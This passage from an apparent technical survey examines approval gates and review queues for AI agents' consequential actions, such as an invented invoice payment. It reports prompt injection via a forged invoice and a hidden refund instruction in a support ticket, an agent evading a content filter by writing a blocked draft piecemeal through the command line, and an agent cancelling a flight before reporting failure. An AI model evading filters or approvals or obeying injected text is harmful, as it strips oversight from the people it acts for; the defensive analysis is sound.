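and executes the action if q is at least τ, a threshold that the operator sets. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, q is 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. At the paper's main setting of τ = 0.68 the gate asks a person, and at τ = 0.60 it executes the action. The threshold trades interruptions against missed questions, but it can't turn a refusal into anything else.

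Chen, Hu and Wang compared the trained model with 18 models that had received no such training. These are some of the results on the test set, in percent:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked | Refused when it should have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 82.1 |
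| GPT-5.5 | 69.8 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 | 3.7 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the same model before training | 52.0 | 23.0 | 47.0 | 56.1 |

Overall accuracy does not separate unnecessary interruptions from failures to ask, a difference that matters to an operator. DeepSeek-V3 interrupts people least often, but it executes more than half of the actions it should have asked about.

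The comparison somewhat overstates the trained model's lead. It had learned from thousands of labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, while the other models had only a prompt, so part of its 18-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 comes from familiarity with the labelling. An email service that the researchers kept out of training is a fairer test. Safety Sentry scored 85.4 percent there and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8 percent, a difference of nine steps out of 198. Safety Sentry asked needlessly more often (16.5 percent against 11.5) but less often failed to ask when it should have (7.7 percent against 20.5). The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.68 by looking at the test set, but choosing it on separate data gave 0.65 and almost the same error rates.

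A more practical problem is that the share of steps that should be executed is probably much higher for a working agent than the 38 percent in the test set. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a day, of which 950 are fine, 40 need a question and 10 should be refused. At the measured rates, the model would queue about 48 of the harmless actions, or one in twenty, and at most 38 of the ones that need a person, so more than half of the queue would be false alarms.

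No single threshold suits every tool. The threshold τ with the lowest combined error was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database application and 0.38 for the ticketing system. These results fit the idea of tiers, with stricter settings for tools where mistakes do more harm.

Users also differ, since one may want to confirm every irreversible step while another has approved a routine job in advance. In tests where a note about the user changed the correct answer, Safety Sentry's accuracy was 88.4 percent without the note and 87.0 percent with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5 to 56.5 percent. Keeping permissions in such notes is risky, however, because the notes can be out of date or planted. In 100 test cases, contradictory or outdated notes lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87 to 81 percent. A standing approval is safer as a rule in the gate, where the model can't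 rewrite it.

The model should also run after the fixed rules, not replace them. It failed to refuse 7.3 percent of the actions it should have refused, and instead either executed them or offered them to a person for approval. It also took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent, so using simple rules to decide the clear cases first saves some time.

### Setting a threshold from a harm budget

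*Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that finds the threshold after the operator states an acceptable average rate of harm. This helps because an operator can't tell from a threshold of 0.68 how many harmful actions will get through. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, swiping and typing.

A model gives each proposed action a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The gate executes the action if *s* is at most τ and holds it otherwise, so here a higher threshold means less caution. Let ℓ be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The loss is

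L(τ) = ℓ · 1{s ≤ τ}

where 1{s ≤ τ} equals 1 if the gate executes the action and 0 if it holds it. The loss is therefore 1 only when a harmful action gets through. Raising τ can add losses but never remove any.

The operator then needs *n* calibration actions, which are past actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and that the scoring model did not train on. For a harm budget α, the threshold is the largest τ for which

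(L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration actions and a budget of 1 percent, a threshold that lets *k* harmful actions through must satisfy (k + 1)/1000 ≤ 0.01, so *k* can be at most 9. If 40 of the 999 actions are harmful, the operator sorts those 40 from lowest score to highest and finds the tenth, which in this example scores 0.31. The operator then sets the threshold just below 0.31. (The formula gives 0.31 itself, and with that threshold the gate must also hold actions that score exactly 0.31.) Nine harmful actions pass, and the gate holds the other 31 along with every harmless action that scored 0.31 or more.

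Calibration keeps the harm rate within budget even if the scores are poor. A bad scoring model gives many harmless actions high scores and some harmful ones low scores. This lowers the threshold and fills the queue with harmless actions, which gives reviewers more work.

The added 1 in the formula stands for the next action, whose label is unknown, and counts it as the worst case, a harmful action that is let through. The guarantee requires only *exchangeability*, which means that the 999 old actions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the operator knew all 1,000 labels, they could choose the highest threshold that kept the average loss within 1 percent. The new action is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that threshold would also be at most 1 percent. The real threshold is calculated using the worst-case loss for the new action, so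 it can't be higher than this one. Since lowering the threshold never adds loss, the 1 percent limit also holds for the real threshold.

Small budgets require a lot of labelled data. Even if no harmful calibration action passes, the left side of the condition is 1/(n + 1), so a budget of 1 percent requires at least 99 labelled actions, and a budget of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999. Few companies will have that many for the actions they worry about most.

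The bound is an average over all proposed actions, including those the gate holds, so the harm rate among executed actions can be higher. Feng and colleagues write that a 1 percent budget ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", but their formula does not guarantee this. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the gate executes 200, of which 10 are harmful, those 10 are 1 percent of the proposed actions, which meets the budget, but 5 percent of the executed ones. The loss also counts every harm as 1, whether the agent deleted a photo or emptied a bank account. An operator who wants to account for severity can calibrate separately for each risk tier, if there is enough data.

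Exchangeability is the weakest point, because apps change, users install new ones, and the steps of a single task depend on each other. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to calibration actions from apps that are common in actual use, and keeping the steps of a task together when they split the data. These fixes are sensible for ordinary change, but they don't help against an attacker who keeps adjusting a forged invoice until the payment gets a low score, because that payment has been selected for its score and is no longer exchangeable with the calibration actions.

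In a check with 1,075 held-out actions and a 5 percent budget, the method chose a threshold of 0.952. The gate executed about 90 percent of the actions, and harmful actions that ran made up 2.4 percent of the total, which was within the budget. With fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, that harmful share was lower, at 0.6 to 1.9 percent, and the gate still executed 86 to 89 percent of the actions. Compared with the strictest fixed threshold, the calibrated gate executed four percentage points more actions but let through about four times as many harmful ones. This is expected because the method selects the most permissive threshold that the budget allows. An operator who wants less harm needs to set a smaller α.

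CORA's results were weaker on 150 deliberately harmful phone tasks. The guarantee doesn't apply to these tasks because they came from a different source than the calibration data. Harmful executed steps made up 4.4 percent of all steps with CORA and 3.6 percent with AutoGLM, a phone agent running without a guard. But CORA executed 80 percent of its proposed steps, compared with 44 percent for AutoGLM, so its harm rate per executed step was lower, at 5.3 percent compared with 6.4 percent. The paper calls the share of executed steps "goal achievement", but that share doesn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks.

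When CORA holds an action, a second model reads it and chooses whether to abort the task, let the agent reconsider, or ask the user to confirm, so not every held action goes to a person. Letting the agent reconsider is a good response to a mis-aimed tap, and it spares the user from reviewing trivial mistakes.

### Agents that stop by themselves

A simpler alternative is to add a paragraph to the agent's prompt telling it to stop when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 scenarios. A language model simulated the tools, such as a bank, smart lock or hospital system, by generating their responses. The user's requests were well-meant but left out important information. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to move all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

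Each model ran with three prompts. The first didn't mention stopping, the second let the agent quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Offering the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while the explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72 percent of the tasks. GPT-5's score rose from 1.78 to 2.11, and it quit 12 percent. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. An operator who switches an agent to a different model may therefore lose the protection even if the prompt stays the same.

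The small loss of helpfulness was measured only on requests that were missing something, so quitting was often the right answer. The study therefore can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a clear task.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to act and when to refuse, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in a pair differ by one change to the request, the tools or the data, which makes acting right in one task and wrong in the other. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't be expected to exceed 25 percent.

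Of 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5 percent of the pairs right. Thirteen models scored below 50 percent. Liu and colleagues found that this ability was largely independent of how well a model solves tasks, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily a better judge of when to stop. An agent also fails a pair if it holds back when it should have acted, so the score doesn't measure how often agents take harmful actions. Each model attempted each task only once.

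In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work, for example when a tool fails or two records conflict. Some agents noticed the problem too late. One task asked for a flight to be cancelled and a window seat booked on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and then reported that they could not complete the request, which sounds cautious but left the traveller without a flight. Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc abstention*, and it is why they check the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message.

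A gate outside the agent acts before the cancellation runs, whether or not the agent has noticed a problem. It can hold every cancellation, or only those for which the agent hasn't yet found a replacement seat. It also doesn't rely on the agent to flag a forged invoice that may already have misled it.

The agent has information that a gate may lack. It has read the whole conversation, while a gate that receives only tool calls may not have the user's original request, as Errico points out. The agent may also notice an oddity that no rule covers, such as an invoice in a language the supplier has never used. The routing rule therefore queues any action the agent asks to have reviewed, even if the gate would have allowed it, but the agent's confidence does not keep an action out of the queue if the gate would have queued it.

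## What the queue stores

The reviewer may not open the record until hours after the routing rule sends the $4,200 payment to the queue. By then the agent's process may have ended, and its conversation may be gone. The record therefore has to hold enough information for the reviewer to judge the payment, and for the executor to make it, without the agent's help.

### A saved record and a paused program

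The queue is local, so its records stay inside the agent system's boundary, unlike a draft in the bank's portal. In a small deployment, the queue can be a single database file to which the agent's process may add records but not change existing ones.

Many frameworks instead hold the action in a running program. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents that packages the tool's name, the arguments and the rationale, asks the user for approval in a chat app, and keeps the agent's session live until the user answers. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security framework for AI assistants in which the agent's code waits at the proposed call until a person allows or denies it. These designs work when answers come within minutes, but a pause that exists only in a process's memory is lost when the process ends.

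The loss can also be mistaken for a decision. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent runtimes, describes a program that answers an open approval request with "cancel" as it shuts down. The agent later treats this as a refusal. In the invoice case, it would conclude that the accounts department had rejected the payment when nobody had seen the request. Joshi draws mostly on his experience building his own runtime, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

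Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, tested restarts with LangChain's Deep Agents framework. When they rebuilt the workflow with the same store and conversation identifier, the pending call was still there and the approval applied to it. When they rebuilt it with an empty store, the pending work was gone. When they sent the approval under a different identifier, the original request stayed pending. A queue record therefore needs a permanent identifier as well as durable storage.

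The record must also hold the exact call. If the system stored only a description, such as "pay the supplier's invoice", and had the model write the call again after approval, the new call might have a different amount or account. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by saving the tool name, the parameters, the entities they refer to and the risk assessment, and resuming from that copy.

### The record for the $4,200 payment

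This is an invented record for the invoice example:

| Field | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Q-0417 | Fallback code |
| Exact action | Pay 4,200.00 US dollars to the new account (number in full), reference INV-2291 | Model, copied unchanged |
| Target | Payment service of the company's bank; supplier 118 | Fallback code |
| Reason for the block | Rule 12, version 5: account changed within the last 30 days | Gate |
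| Agent's reason | "Invoice matches purchase order 880 and is due on 9 October" | Model |
| Evidence | Copy of the invoice, emailed from outside on 5 October at 16:20; copy of the supplier's entry, read on 6 October at 10:14 | Runtime |
| Work already done | Invoice matched to the order; ledger entry saved as unpaid | Runtime |
| Steps that depend on it | Mark the invoice as paid; send the supplier a payment notice | Runtime |
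| Idempotency key | 118/INV-2291/payment-1 | Fallback code |
| Expiry | 9 October, 17:00 | Company policy |
| Status | Waiting since 6 October, 10:14 | Fallback code |

The queue stores the gate's reason and the agent's reason in separate fields because a forged invoice can influence only the agent's. It stores copies of the evidence because a linked document could change before the reviewer opens it. Each copy has a timestamp so the reviewer can see how old the information is.

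*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter record, because a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. The system saves the evidence and its *hash*, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents change. It also saves the reviewer's identity, the policy version and the version of the software that displayed the evidence. If the reviewer edits the action, the system stores hashes of the original, the change and the result. In the invoice case, an auditor could then confirm that the model proposed the new account and the reviewer restored the old one.

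Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether such records are feasible by reconstructing them from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. Their replay reproduced the hash in every trace that included one. They did not compare the design with a working approval system. A saved copy can't include what a reviewer learns elsewhere, such as in a phone call to a supplier, so the reviewer has to add a note about it.

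The record should also include where the evidence came from. Xia and colleagues tested a plugin that labels text from untrusted sources and blocks file edits while such text is in use. The plugin kept its labels in memory. Changing only its log location made the runtime reload the plugin, which erased the labels. The plugin then allowed an edit it should have blocked, even though the untrusted text was still in the model's input. Versions that stored the labels elsewhere, or rebuilt them from the conversation history, still blocked the edit.

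### The idempotency key

Suppose the reviewer approves the payment and the executor sends it. The bank transfers the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The executor receives no reply, just as it would if the request had never reached the bank. If it doesn't try again, the supplier may go unpaid, but an ordinary second request may pay the supplier twice, for a total of $8,400.

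An *idempotency key* solves this by letting the bank recognise the second request as a repeat. The executor sends the key with the payment, and the bank stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and transfers nothing.

This works only if the system creates the key once and saves it before the first attempt. A program that generates a new key for each retry has no protection. The bank must also support keys and keep them on record long enough, which matters when queued records wait for days. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that carrying out an action exactly once depends on how the receiving system handles the key.

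The key determines which requests count as the same payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive it from the hash of the approval record, so retries of one approved action share a key. But if the agent proposes the same invoice twice and a reviewer approves both records, the keys differ and the bank pays twice. A key built from the supplier and invoice number catches that duplicate. A key built from the supplier and amount would also block a second, genuine invoice from the same supplier for $4,200.

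The "payment-1" at the end of the example key allows for instalments and for a new attempt after the bank has definitely refused the first, since the bank might return the stored refusal if the old key were reused. Fixed code should build the key, because a model could cause a duplicate payment by varying it or block a genuine payment by reusing an old one. No key can prevent a duplicate if a colleague has already paid the invoice by hand in the bank's portal.

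### Status and allowed changes

The status field determines what can happen to the record next. These states and transitions are enough for the payment:

| Status | Meaning | Allowed next status |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Nobody has decided | Approved, discarded, expired |
| Approved | A person has approved the exact action, and the executor has not started | Sending; waiting, if the approval has gone stale |
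| Sending | The executor has started and may have contacted the bank | Done, not carried out, sent but outcome unknown |
| Sent but outcome unknown | The bank may have made the payment, but no reply arrived | Done or not carried out, after a check; sending, with the same key |
| Not carried out | The bank has confirmed that it made no payment | Waiting |
| Done, discarded or expired | Final | None |

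A record cannot move directly from waiting to sending. The agent's side can only create waiting records, the reviewer's tool can approve or discard them, and only the executor can mark one as sending. An agent with permission to edit the database file could bypass these restrictions by changing a record's status from "waiting" to "approved".

The executor changes the status to sending before it contacts the bank. If it crashes while the status is still approved, it has sent nothing and can start safely. If it crashes during sending, the restarted program marks the outcome as unknown. Joshi's runtime also logs a call that has side effects before running it, and after a crash it labels an unfinished call "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The method passed tests in which Joshi killed the process at set points, but it gave the same label to calls that had never started, so someone would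 have to investigate an action that never happened.

Joshi's log entries survive if the process is killed but may be lost in a power cut, because his runtime passes them to the operating system without forcing them onto the disk. Forcing each write is slower, but a payment queue handles few enough records that the delay is acceptable.

An unknown outcome should be checked with the bank, by key or reference number. If the bank supports keys, the executor can just repeat the request with the same key. If it doesn't, a person should check the account before anyone resends the payment, keeping in mind that the first request may still be in progress.

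Expired and discarded are separate statuses because only a discarded record reflects a person's decision. *Right to History* (2026), a design for verifiable agent execution, treats a timeout as a rejection, which is safe for the bank account but gives an auditor less information. The design also reserves part of the agent's budget when it holds an action. Once the action is approved, it goes through all the checks again with a marker that prevents the money from being reserved twice. A gate that keeps running totals for each supplier needs a similar marker.

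### Saving the work around the action

By the time the gate blocks the payment, the agent has matched the invoice to an order and made a ledger entry. If the system restarts the task after approval, the agent may make the ledger entry again.

Xia and colleagues produced this fault in a software maintenance task. When the runtime saved the result of each tool call separately, resuming after approval didn't repeat a finished edit, and the project passed all 390 tests. When they put the finished edit and a pending edit into a single step, resuming repeated the finished edit whether the reviewer had approved or rejected the pending one. After an approval, the duplicate stopped the program from compiling. The accounts agent should therefore save a checkpoint after the ledger entry and before it proposes the payment.

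A checkpoint helps the program continue, but a reviewer who wants to finish the job by hand needs something readable. The record can include the matched order as an ordinary document and the unsent notice to the supplier as a draft, so that the reviewer can use the agent's work even if the agent no longer exists.

### Resilient Write

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built the storage tool described in *Resilient Write* after an agent lost a draft in April 2026. The agent was writing a technical report that contained a redacted access key. A content filter recognised the start of the key and rejected the write without explanation. The agent tried the same text five more times, which took about two minutes and several thousand tokens, and then wrote the document in pieces through the command line. Nothing had saved the rejected draft. The paper also lists truncated writes among the session's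 failures but describes only the blocked ones.

The tool sits between the agent and the file system and has six layers:

- A risk check looks for text that a filter is likely to reject, such as access keys.
- A safe write saves the text to a temporary file, forces it onto the disk, reads it back to compare hashes, and only then replaces the old file. A crash leaves the old version or the new one, never half of each.
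- Long documents go into numbered chunks, which the tool joins only if none is missing.
- Structured errors give the cause of a failure and the number of retries left.
- A scratchpad outside the project's own files holds sensitive material.
- A handoff file lists the task's progress, the next steps and the hashes of the last good files, so that a new agent can see what has changed since.

The safe write suits the queue record, and the handoff file resembles the record's fields for finished work and dependent steps. The safe write can also reject a change if the file has changed since the writer last read it. A queue needs the same check when two reviewers open one record, so that the second decision can't overwrite the first.

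When Agyemang and colleagues replayed the April session with the tool, write attempts fell from six to two and no content was lost. This was a single replay of the incident that the tool was designed around. They also measured recovery time and wasted calls during development:

| Method | Recovery time | Wasted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file writing | 10 seconds | 25% |
| Temporary file and rename only | 5.5 seconds | 12.5% |
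| Resilient Write | 2 seconds | 3% |

Writing to a temporary file and then renaming it, a standard technique, accounted for more than half of the improvement in both measures. The paper also claims a 13-fold improvement in agents correcting their own errors and a 50-fold reduction in data loss, but both figures are estimates based partly on a local language model's ranking of how serious each failure was. The tool's 186 automated tests show that the code works as designed, but they don't measure whether agents lose less work.

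A separate benchmark included a handoff in which one agent saved partial work and another continued it. Of 13 models with three attempts each, eight succeeded every time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Four never succeeded, one probably because its provider was limiting its requests. No model attempted the tasks without the tool, so the benchmark shows that strong models can use a handoff file but not how much it helps them.

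Resilient Write protects each file separately, so a crash could save a queue record without its copy of the invoice. The fallback should save the evidence first and the record last, or put both in one database transaction, which saves both or neither.

### The transactional outbox

Database engineers use a similar pattern called the *transactional outbox*. Suppose a shop's software has to save an order and send a message to the warehouse. If it crashes between the two steps, the order is saved but the warehouse never gets the message. With an outbox, the software writes the order and the unsent message to its database in one transaction. A separate program, the relay, then reads the outbox and sends each message, retrying until it gets a confirmation. Since a retry can deliver a message twice, the recipient needs a way to recognise duplicates, such as an idempotency key.

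Like an outbox, a review queue saves an intended action before anything happens outside the system and leaves the sending to a separate program. But an outbox relay should send each message as soon as possible, because the message reports something the shop has already committed to. A queued payment is only a proposal, and nothing should send it unless a person approves it. If an engineer builds the queue from a ready-made outbox library, the library's relay may send every new payment within seconds, without waiting for approval.

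When the reviewer approves the payment, the system can change its status and write an outbox entry in one transaction, so that the approved payment isn't lost if the system crashes. *Guarded Commits* similarly saves the decision and its evidence before calling the outside service, and retries a failed call with the same key.

### When the queue itself fails

A queue collects material that an intruder would look for. The example record holds a full bank account number and a copy of an invoice. Metere requires every stored file to be encrypted with a key tied to hardware that the organisation controls. Agyemang and colleagues leave their scratchpad unencrypted and rely on the operating system's disk encryption. This protects the files if a laptop is stolen, but not while it is running and another program, perhaps the agent itself, has permission to read them. Their tool can also make the scratchpad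 write-only, so that an agent can add material but not read it back through the tool.

Storing less data is safer still, but it conflicts with giving the reviewer full evidence. The record never needs to include the bank credential, which stays with the executor. The system can delete the copied documents some time after a record reaches a final status. Storing only a hash of an account number doesn't keep the number secret, because someone can hash every plausible number and compare the results.

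If nobody reads a record, the action it describes is in effect refused without anyone having decided to refuse it. Joshi recalls that, of the five runtimes whose waiting rule he saw, four wait indefinitely for an answer. One option he lists is to send a single reminder after a delay, without ever answering on the person's behalf. A queue also needs a named owner and an alarm based on the age of its oldest waiting record, since the number of records can look normal even when one has been waiting for a month.

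Finally, the store can be lost or damaged. A backup protects against this but can cause duplicate payments. If the company restores Monday's backup on Wednesday, a payment made on Tuesday appears as approved and unsent. After a restore, the system should treat every payment that might have gone out since the backup as having an unknown outcome, including those still waiting when the backup was made.

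Even an intact store doesn't guarantee that an approved action will run. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that restart tests with a local database showed no new faults, but that a framework could lose a pending action when it combined several approval replies. Control tests ruled out the storage as the cause. Recording each decision against its own record makes such a loss visible, because the payment stays "approved" and never moves to "sending".

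## Whether a suspended action really stays suspended

A reviewer who sees a payment marked "waiting" assumes that it hasn't gone out and that rejecting it will prevent it. Whether that is true depends on the software that runs the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably holds back effects when a person or a time limit stops the agent. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, who also built the fix it recommends. But its core tests are small programs that run without a language model and give the same result every time, so other engineers can repeat them.

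### Four guarantees

Khan sets out what an operator would expect from a stop:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, each effect happens at most once.
- After the system reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of that run occurs.

Each guarantee applies at the commit point, so a tool may prepare a payment during the pause but not send it. A system that never carried out any action would satisfy all four guarantees, because none of them requires anyone to reach a decision.

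Framework makers don't formally promise any of this. Khan infers the guarantees from feature names and documentation. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the manual page on pausing agents built with the LangGraph framework, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", and OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Most readers would take either description to mean that the whole run stops.

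### How a parallel step gets past the pause

Frameworks save time by running independent steps at once. LangGraph represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, called nodes. Suppose one node asks a reviewer to approve the $4,200 payment and another emails the supplier a payment notice. Neither uses the other's output, so the developer lets them run in parallel:

1. LangGraph starts both nodes in the same step.
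2. The approval node calls the pause function, which stops that node by raising an exception, a signal that interrupts a program.
3. The other node is already running, and it sends the email.
4. LangGraph saves the state of the run and returns control to the program that started it.
5. That program shows the reviewer the question.

The reviewer can still reject the payment, but a parallel node has already emailed the supplier to say the money is coming. Answering faster wouldn't help, because the reviewer sees the approval request only after the email has gone. Khan calls this a *sibling leak*. The same leak would occur if the parallel node made a payment instead of sending an email.

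An approval pause in LangGraph keeps later steps from starting, but it doesn't stop other actions in the same step. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval pause and one to three actions, to see which actions took effect before anyone decided. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause did. None of the 331 actions due in later steps on parallel branches did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval node on its own path.

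A gate that checks each call separately, as in the invoice example, would hold the payment regardless of which other calls ran with it. But it might let the notice through if its rules allow emails to known suppliers. The gate should therefore examine all the calls the model issues in the same batch before any of them runs, and hold those that depend on a blocked action.

### Results by framework

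Five of the six frameworks can pause to ask for approval before an action, and in all five an action can get past the pause. Two of the five are versions of LangGraph for different programming languages, so the five represent four independent designs. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause before the action.

| Framework | Parallel action takes effect during the pause | Earlier effect repeats on resume | Effect occurs after cancellation | Effect occurs after a timeout |
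|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| CrewAI | No pause to test | Not tested | Yes, on worker threads | After the deadline, but before the error appears |

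Khan tested particular releases, and later ones may behave differently.

### Effects that happen twice

When the reviewer answers, LangGraph runs the whole node again from the top instead of continuing from the line where it paused. As LangChain explains, it uses the stored answer when it reaches the pause again. Any effect that came before the pause therefore happens again, as Khan's tests confirmed in both versions of LangGraph.

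LangChain recommends that developers put side effects after the pause, move them to a separate node, or make them safe to repeat. It also suggests wrapping each side effect in its own task, so that LangGraph can retrieve the saved result when it resumes. These measures work only if developers know about them. In a LangChain forum question, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer describes having to split nodes in two so that the work before a pause runs only once.

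Restarting the node can also attach an approval to the wrong action. If one node pauses several times, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a node asks about each payment in a list. If the list changes while the reviewer is deciding, the approval for the original first payment goes to whichever payment is now first. LangChain warns developers not to loop over lists that may change. A queue avoids the problem by attaching each decision to a record's permanent identifier.

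The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks don't repeat the effect, because they keep the results of completed work when they resume. But Khan found that one LangGraph setting doesn't guarantee that a finished step's results are stored before the next checkpoint. After a crash at the same point on two computers, only one repeated the effect. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate.

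### Effects that arrive after a stop

Cancelling a run often stops the program that is waiting for a tool but not the tool itself. Python frameworks commonly run slow tools on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that continues after the caller stops waiting. In all five Python frameworks, such a tool took effect after the cancellation had reached the caller. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style, which lets a program interrupt them at set points, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. The same logic in JavaScript did not stop. Whether a payment stops can therefore depend on how the tool is written, which the person pressing the stop button can't see.

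Timeouts create a similar problem, with the added risk that a program treats the timeout as a failure and tries again. OpenAI's framework avoids part of this problem by not allowing its built-in timeout on tools that it can't cancel. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool has finished, so the timeout doesn't prevent the action.

In the queue, a cancelled or timed-out payment should therefore get the status "sent but outcome unknown".

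### What a durable-execution engine fixes

Engineers often recommend a *durable-execution engine* for problems like these. It records the result of each finished step, so after a crash it can rebuild the program's state from the records instead of repeating the work. Khan ran equivalent tests on Temporal, an engine that runs steps affecting outside systems in units called activities.

Temporal prevented only the repeated execution. When Khan forced it to rebuild a run that was waiting for approval, the effect from before the pause happened just once. But a parallel activity took effect during the wait, and other activities took effect after the caller had received a cancellation or timeout.

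Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises, since Temporal never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others, and it documents the limits of cancellation. Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that an activity can receive a cancellation only if it sends heartbeats, which are regular signals that it is still working. Even then, the activity may ignore the cancellation. In Khan's test, an activity that sent heartbeats stopped before taking effect.

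Khan switched off automatic retries for these tests, so they don't cover the duplicates that retries can cause. Temporal can't directly detect a lost activity, so it waits for a time limit and then tries again under the developer's retry policy, although the original attempt may still be running. In *startToCloseTimeout not terminating execution of activity*, Jones describes a timed-out activity that kept running while the next scheduled run of the same job started. According to a reply in another thread on Temporal's forum, *Best practices for long-running activities*, there is no hard guarantee against two attempts running at the same time. A payment therefore still needs an idempotency key.

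Khan also argues that moving an existing agent to such an engine means rewriting its control flow. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* describes a plugin that should reduce this work for LangGraph agents, although the developer still has to decide whether each node runs as an activity. Going by Khan's results, the agent would still need another way to hold back parallel actions.

### How often the leak happens

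The leak can occur only when the model issues a consequential call together with at least one other call. To measure how often models do this, Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model. GPT-4o issued calls in this combination in 14 percent of runs, the highest average in the main comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent. The rate varied widely between tasks, with GPT-4o reaching 75 out of 100 runs on one clean-up task. It also varied by hosting provider. Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined calls this way through one provider, but did so in 8 percent of the usable runs through another.

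Khan then connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow, using three tasks that had triggered the plan. In 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18 percent, the consequential action took effect during the pause:

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 |

Every plan of this kind led to a leak, partly because Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the action had come after its own pause, LangGraph would have held it, as it did in the random workflows. The 18 percent therefore measures how often these models produced a risky plan on three selected tasks, in a workflow that already allowed the leak.

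Models mostly issued writes one at a time when Khan tested them on tasks designed by others. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a standard benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Of the 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included an action that would need approval, and none of these combined it with a harmless lookup. Claude never issued two writes together, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 turns that included an action needing approval. In a real deployment, the second write could take effect while a person was reviewing the first.

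Agents are more likely to issue actions in parallel on some tasks than on others. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each had two independent effects, such as deploying software and announcing the release, and it issued both actions in one turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose the jobs because they had two independent effects, but jobs with several writes aren't unusual. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two writes.

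An attacker can also cause the risky plan. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and ran each of four models on it 100 times. GPT-4o issued the refund alongside other calls 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash never. The refund went through during the pause in all 121 cases.

There is less evidence from actual use. Khan found 13 public reports of failures in pausing, resuming or cancelling, but none in which a parallel action took effect while someone was deciding. Operators might not notice such a leak, or might blame the tool for it, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. GPT-4o, which leaked most often, dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

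### SoundGate, an external gate

If a framework runs actions in parallel and a pause stops only its own branch, the framework has three options. It can make every action in the step wait for the decision, which loses the time saved by running them in parallel. It can let the other actions run before the decision, which is the leak. Or it can require each action to get permission from a separate component just before its commit point. Khan notes that this component could be built into a framework, but puts it in a separate program, SoundGate, so that one gate can serve several frameworks even if their makers haven't fixed them.

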